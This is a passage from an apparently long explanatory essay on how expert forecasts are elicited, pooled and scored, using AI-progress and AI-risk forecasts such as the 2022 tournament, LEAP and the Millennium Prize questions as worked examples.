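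Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five questionnaires. People can converge on a wrong number, however. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that checked accuracy. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about experts forecasting a new technology.

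The IDEA protocol keeps the private answers and adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate.

1. Each expert looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For quantities, they also state how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. The experts see one another's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. They need not agree.
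3. Each gives a second, private answer.
4. The facilitator combines the second answers, usually as a simple average.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested how the way experts are asked for a range affects their overconfidence. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which was still overconfident but better than earlier studies had found. Hemming and colleagues (2018) then tested the whole protocol, including group discussion, on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. A similar discussion might well have exposed the problem with LEAP's scenario question before anyone published a figure.

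Roger Cooke's classical model gives some experts more weight than others. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For every quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possibilities into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values for 20 test questions should fall into the bins about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, in order.

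The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 in the four bins scores about 0.62. One with 5 in each bin, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, scores about 0.00014. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts don't gain by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Experts below a chosen level of calibration get no weight, and the result is an average of the others' answers, weighted by this product.

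Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. They used most of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

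For forecasts of AGI, the difficulty is finding test questions. An analyst could ask experts about next year's benchmark scores or data-centre spending, and would learn who is well calibrated about those. But the analyst would have to assume that the same people are better judges of 2050, because the method cannot test this.

### Pooling the answers

Combining many answers into one requires a formula, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the wording of the question. Besides the familiar mean and median, one option is the geometric mean of odds. One computes it by converting each of the n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

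Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The table shows their pooled answers before and after one of them changes their mind.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 13.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean barely changes whether an expert says 0.1% or 0.001%, but it depends heavily on the most worried expert's estimate. The median stays the same when either estimate changes. The geometric mean of odds changes with both, which is an advantage if the expert who gives 0.001% has good grounds for it but a drawback if the figure is bravado. In AI Impacts' survey, the mean estimate for AI-caused extinction was 16% and the median was 5% because a minority gave very high answers, as in the first row.

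Adamczewski wanted to try the geometric mean of odds on the survey's dates but could not apply it directly, because many respondents had entered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, a single 100% makes it one, and having both makes it undefined. He could replace these answers with less extreme ones, but the result would then depend heavily on the cutoff he chose. He settled on the median, with very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

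No formula helps much when opinion is split. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability of every occupation being automated by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while another put it near 100%. Averaging the two gives a probability in the middle, an answer few respondents gave.

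## Checking forecasts against what happened

Some forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, so researchers can compare them with what happened. A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, because an event can happen even when 9% was the right probability for it. Comparing forecasters fairly requires a formula for scoring probabilities and enough questions for luck to even out.

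### Scoring a probability

Forecasters mostly use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is also 0, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

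In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, so their scores are:

| | Domain experts (8.6%) | Superforecasters (2.3%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.835 | 0.955 |
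| Logarithmic score | −2.45 | −3.77 |
| Brier score if there had been no gold | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic score if there had been no gold | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Both groups did badly, and their Brier scores were almost equally bad. Their logarithmic scores differ more clearly, by 1.32. This is the logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the gold 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did.

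Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports the probability she believes. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed 60% would minimize her expected penalty by reporting 100%.

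A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use, like one who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days. A calibrated forecaster who can also tell the wet days from the dry ones does better under the scoring rules.

Measuring differences in skill between forecasters takes many questions. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. They would have to answer about 230 questions for the first to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

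### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the 6% and 1% estimates for human extinction by 2100. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

Four of the decided questions measured AI progress. Besides the Olympiad, they covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

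| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists may expect more from their own field than outsiders do, which would explain why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

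Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

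Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. The selection of questions partly explains these results, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change method would presumably have done badly if tested only on the AI benchmark questions.

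The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. With 38 questions and such small differences in skill, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. For now, though, nobody can use the short-run record to choose between the 6% and the 1%.

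### A survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were therefore much more bullish on AI than the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

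| | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
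| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but this doesn't show that the individual forecasters were calibrated. Checking that would require the range each of them thought likely. The RE-Bench result is also less exact than it looks, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and some of the best models were not tested on it.

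Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some of the respondents who explained their answers had expected companies to keep high scores quiet, because skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. Others had thought the test was hard and hadn't extended the existing trend.

Extending the past trend would still have underestimated revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold to $30.4 billion. Respondents had very high expectations of AI, yet they underestimated its revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

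The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the first two as correct, but the average Brier score for the three is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

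which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to conclude anything about skill, though they do show how "correct" can flatter a forecast of 60%.

People who expected machines to master every task by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could be due to chance. This is not very surprising, because people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them, which no benchmark result settles, is how far they think a high score indicates progress towards machines that can do everything.

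### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP, the monthly panel that gave a median of 2050 for AGI, has also made short-run forecasts that turned out too low. Murphy and colleagues had noted in 2025 that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter there noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so two or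 three problems can put a forecast off by years.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, close to the experts' 3.4 and the public's 3. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8 and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. That one model doubled the time horizon and put it above the public's forecast. With more than seven months of the year left, a further 13% increase would take it past the superforecasters' forecast too. The year-end value therefore depends a good deal on when companies release models and when METR tests them, which forecasters also have to guess.

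For eight-hour tasks, the median expert expected an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These dates are far enough apart that METR's measurements should soon start to indicate which group's forecast is most accurate.

One forecaster's own scorecard shows how hard it can be to judge a forecasting record. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage four of the first five and one of the second. By August 13, AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably produced a simple video game to the required standard. They were close to making a coherent four-minute film, and the result for a child's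 birthday party was unclear. They had not managed four of the harder tasks, including planning a wedding.

The fifth was to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, and that by early March the January forecast for the time horizon had looked too low. The counts of three and perhaps one are roughly what the original probabilities implied for December, so the conclusion depends on how early in the year the tasks were completed.

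### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with those of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on LEAP and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

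| By | Median expert | Mayland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

Two of the problems were solved within fifteen months of the survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on September 8 that mathematicians at OpenAI had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

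*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, is the first-hand source for the correctness of Alpöge's proof. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library. Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people compiled it, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted it.

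This certifies the proof but does not mention AI. The evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, contributed comes from Alpöge's own account. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he credits the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

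Neither proof counts yet under LEAP's resolution criteria, although the event given a 10% chance appears to have happened a year early. As Mayland describes the criteria, the Clay institute must accept the problem as solved, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists must also judge that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

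The 2027 question will resolve "no" because the rules require a two-year wait and no solution had appeared by the end of 2025. Mayland had read the rules and put the chance at 2%, so his Brier score for that date will be 0.0004. The median expert's score will be worse, at 0.01, even though an expert who gave 10% because AI was getting good at mathematics had understood something important.

The 2030 question is still open. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will not validate the Navier-Stokes solution for at least two years and will consider whether it depends crucially on earlier findings. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the process "deliberately unhurried".

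Publication may be the obstacle for the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no journal is likely to print. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the Clay institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but it still wants broad acceptance based on human understanding and expects reaching that to be arduous. The only prize it has awarded, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would take both proofs past 2030 but still well before 2040.

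It is therefore hard to tell from the experts' forecasts what they believed about AI. LEAP collected written reasons, and many people with low forecasts cited the two-year rule. Others argued that current AI could not make the conceptual breakthroughs these problems need, and one specialist wrote that it seemed unable to do such creative work "at all". One person could have answered 10% for 2030 because of the two-year rule, and another could have given the same answer because they doubted AI's abilities. The first person may still turn out to be right, but events contradicted the second person's reasoning in about a year.

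Many of those with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. A competitor solved it about twenty months after the remark. Mayland had given the remark more weight than anything else and was surprised that other panelists seemed not to.

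Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* avoided the problem of dates by asking whether the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI. The community forecast from 225 people was 40%. The question is about who or what solves a problem first, so someone who expected a solution in 2026 and someone who expected one in 2090 could give the same forecast.

### What one surprise proves

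A quarter of LEAP's experts gave "yes" on the 2030 question at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. If the Clay institute awards a prize in time and the answer is "yes", a forecaster who said 50% will have given the outcome five times the probability of one who said 10%, so the result will favour the first over the second by five to one.

How much that should change a reader's mind depends on where the reader started. By Bayes' rule,

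odds after = odds before × (0.50 / 0.10)

If the answer is "yes", someone who had thought the two forecasters' views of AI equally likely to be right should now favour the first by five to one, while someone who had thought the second ten times as likely to be right should still favour the second, but only by two to one. If the answer is "no", the evidence favours the second forecaster, but less strongly, by 0.90 / 0.50, or 1.8 to one.

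The difference grows as the probabilities get smaller. One of the tournament questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99 / 0.91, or only about 1.09 to one.

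Several surprises together should count for more than one. If one person had given the experts' probabilities on all four AI questions in the tournament and another had given the superforecasters', the ratios between their probabilities for what happened would be about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The product, about 65, is the right combined ratio only if the outcomes were independent given each person's view. But they had a common cause, since language models improved faster than expected and that raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. If the four outcomes had been perfectly correlated, together they would count as about as much evidence as one of them, a ratio somewhere between two and four to one.

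The choice of surprises also affects whose forecasts look good. People who expect rapid change look prescient if the list includes the Olympiad, the Riemann hypothesis and AI revenue, but less so if it also includes cheap hydrogen and public alarm about AI.

Even a fair list is evidence only about the subjects it covers. The five-to-one figure concerns AI's ability to solve hard mathematical problems and get the solutions accepted. It is evidence about a forecast of AGI only to the extent that the same belief produced both numbers, and it is weaker evidence still about a forecast of extinction.

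### Overestimates of very rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters' track records can't show whose estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction to prefer, for example when one says 1% and another says one in a million. A forecaster can have an excellent record on everyday questions while overestimating rare events ten-thousandfold, and they hold that no scoring rule penalises this enough for anyone to notice. This is part of their wider case against using such estimates in government.

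In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better. How many questions must each answer before F has a 95% chance of being ahead?

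Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G makes a mistake only on those, and each mistake worsens its score only slightly. With a floor of ε = 0.01, G's average disadvantage over all questions is about ε²/4 (0.000025) on the logarithmic score and ε³/3 (0.0000003) on the Brier score. Because scores vary a great deal from question to question, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that detecting this disadvantage would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They leave out constant factors, and including them gives about two billion and two trillion.

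These numbers are so large mostly because F and G answer different questions, so most of the variation in their scores comes from which questions each happened to get and how those turned out. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and luck on those questions cancels out. The same calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions with either score, which is far fewer than a trillion but still far more than the 38 in the tournament.

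A test aimed at rare events needs fewer still. Take 300 unrelated events that F considers one-in-a-million and G puts at 1%. If F is right, almost certainly none of them will happen. If G is right, the chance that none happens is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean sheet would favour F by about twenty to one. Someone could assemble such a list, although it would have to be long and the events would have to be truly unrelated. Telling one in ten thousand from one in a million in the same way would take about 30,000 events. The overestimate is therefore detectable in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor write, but the records that forecasters actually have are much too short and contain the wrong questions.

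They also argue that the scores push forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range. That conclusion is too strong, as their own footnote implies, because the best report is the average of the range, weighted by how plausible each value is. That average can still be much closer to the top of the range than people expect. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, 5,000 times the lower figure.

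Their objection about similarity is harder to answer. If someone with a good record of forecasting elections predicts that aliens will land within a year, nobody should believe it, because the two subjects are so different. Likewise, a forecaster could pass the 300-event test on volcanoes, bank failures and plane crashes and still be wrong about AI by a factor of a thousand.

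## Testing forecasts whose outcome is decades away

People have to decide whether to trust a forecast about 2100 long before its outcome is known. Researchers can look at how well people did on past long-range questions, and they can run indirect tests on current forecasts.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Old long-range forecasts are rarely much help. Open Philanthropy points out that many are too imprecise to score, and that others concern quantities that may no longer be measured reliably. One exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 by asking specialists in world politics precise questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

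Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some respondents were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. The study compared both with two mechanical rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the frequency with which the event went on to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

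| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

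Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but people still beat both rules at 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons but no better on borders. When a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had on average given it a 72% chance and generalists 52%. When a country did not, the averages were 9% for specialists and 13% for generalists.

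The evidence is thin. The specialists' lead depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that went on to become nuclear powers. Respondents spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success, and they accept that this biased the test in its favor.

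The 1997 group also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave 11% and the others 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better, though a single nuclear war would have reversed that. For the next 100 years, the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%. These forecasts are so close that trusting the specialists more because of their record would barely change a reader's estimate for the period to 2097.

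### Probabilities that fit together

On the day of a forecast, anyone can check whether the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. For example, the chance of an event within 25 years cannot be lower than its chance within 10, and P(A and B) must equal P(A|B)P(B).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance to a serious AI accident by 2030. If the accident happens, she thinks the catastrophe has a 60% chance. (All three numbers are invented.) The chance of both is then

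0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

A catastrophe that follows an accident is one kind of catastrophe, so its chance cannot be 12% if the chance of any catastrophe at all is 10%.

An opponent can exploit this with three trades at the forecaster's prices. She sells a $100 bet on the catastrophe for $60, refundable if there is no accident. She also sells six tenths of a $100 ticket on the accident for $12 and buys a $100 ticket on the catastrophe for $10.

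- If the accident and the catastrophe both happen, she makes $40 on the refundable bet and $48 on the accident, and loses $90 on the ticket she sold.
- If only the accident happens, she loses $60, makes $48 and keeps the $10.
- If neither happens, she gets her $60 back, loses $12 and keeps the $10.
- If only the catastrophe happens, she gets her $60 back, loses $12 and loses $90 on the ticket she sold.

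She loses $2 in each of the first three cases and $102 in the last. She could make her forecast coherent by raising the 10% or by lowering either of the other numbers, and the rules of probability do not determine which she should change. Her revised forecast could still be wrong, because a person who gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.01% and one who gives it 90% can both be coherent.

Coherence is therefore useful as a test mainly if coherent people also tend to be accurate. The study of nuclear weapons and borders offers some evidence of this. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

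1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.41

By this standard, most people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more raised them too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula and were the most accurate on nuclear weapons. But the formula assumes that the risk stays constant, so a person who expects the risk to fall can depart from the formula without being incoherent.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews measures for identifying skilled forecasters and groups them roughly by how closely they correlate with skill. Past accuracy is in the first group, agreement with other forecasters is in the second, and coherence is in the third, along with habits such as how often people update their forecasts.

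Language models are easier to test for consistency than people, because a program can ask them thousands of related questions, which would tire a person. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured how much a trader could win by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. For example, if a model gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader could profit by betting against both. The paper also scored the models on questions with known outcomes, and the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. This is encouraging, but the relationship might not hold if developers trained models to pass the checks, because a model could learn to make its forecasts agree with one another without learning anything about the world.

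### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters for good work on questions whose answers may never be known.

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Each person makes a forecast, knowing that the target is the median forecast of the other team.
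3. The organisers pay more the smaller the squared gap between the person's forecast and that median.

If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question well and report what it finds, her best guess at the team's median is her own best estimate of the truth.

Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, for a prize they receive only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these figures can be stable, since nobody gains by departing from what the other two say. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone who does it expects the others who do it to reach the same figure, only 500 million is stable. Rewarding agreement therefore requires forecasters whom the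 others trust to do the work.

In one experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things like the oil price and Covid-19 cases in India later that month. Some competed for prizes for accuracy, some competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some could win prizes only by lottery. The central estimates of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than the lottery group. When the researchers scored the whole range of values each person had given, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding a match with the panel. So rewarding people for matching a good panel can work nearly as well as rewarding them for accuracy, at least for forecasts a few weeks ahead.

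#### The Covid-19 test

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies, assuming the government introduced each one immediately. The estimated number of lives saved by a policy was the difference between the first forecast and the forecast under that policy.

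The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. In the pooled forecast, it would save over 40,000 lives that year. Nobody can check this, because the government did not introduce the combination. Later research on similar measures supports parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gives less support to the high rank of the stay-at-home order.

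The pooled median baseline forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The two teams agreed closely on which policies would work, but their pooled forecasts greatly underestimated the number of deaths.

Reciprocal scoring cannot penalise an error that both teams share. A forecaster who expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 but thought the other team would say 110,000 would have earned the most by reporting 110,000, and her better information would have been lost. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though only by about 15% on average.

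Rewarding people for predicting a panel's answers raises a further difficulty for forecasts of AI risk, because the choice of panel largely determines the forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 near 1% and the domain experts put it near 6%. Someone paid to match either group should give that group's estimate, whatever they believe themselves.

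Superforecasters earned their strong records in tournaments that mostly used questions whose writers thought the event 10% to 90% likely. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the methods for selecting and training superforecasters work for rare, extreme events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend reciprocal scoring for such risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that it would be very valuable even if it improved only forecasts of events one to five years away.

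#### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, has the more modest purpose of rewarding people for saying what they really think when nobody can check the answer.

1. Each person answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040.
2. Each person also predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The organisers count the answers and take the geometric mean of the predicted shares.
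4. Each person gets an information score for the answer they chose, which is ln(actual share / predicted share).
5. The organisers add a prediction score, which is the sum over all answers of actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share). It is zero for someone who predicted the shares exactly and negative for anyone else.

Suppose 30% of a large group say yes and 70% say no, after everyone predicted 20% and 80%. Those who said yes get an information score of ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no get ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

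The scheme rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is a small piece of evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 has one more reason than a doubter to think that view is common. She should therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and expect to score best by reporting it. Prelec's proof assumes a large group of people who start from the same background beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Specialists who disagree about AI may not fit that description. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

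At most, Prelec's method can get people to answer honestly. The 30% in the example gained because there were more of them than anyone expected, and they could still all be wrong about AGI. In the LEAP panel's question about AI scenarios, panelists also predicted other people's answers, but they weren't asked for their own view of the scenarios, which Prelec's method requires.

### Events that would change the forecast

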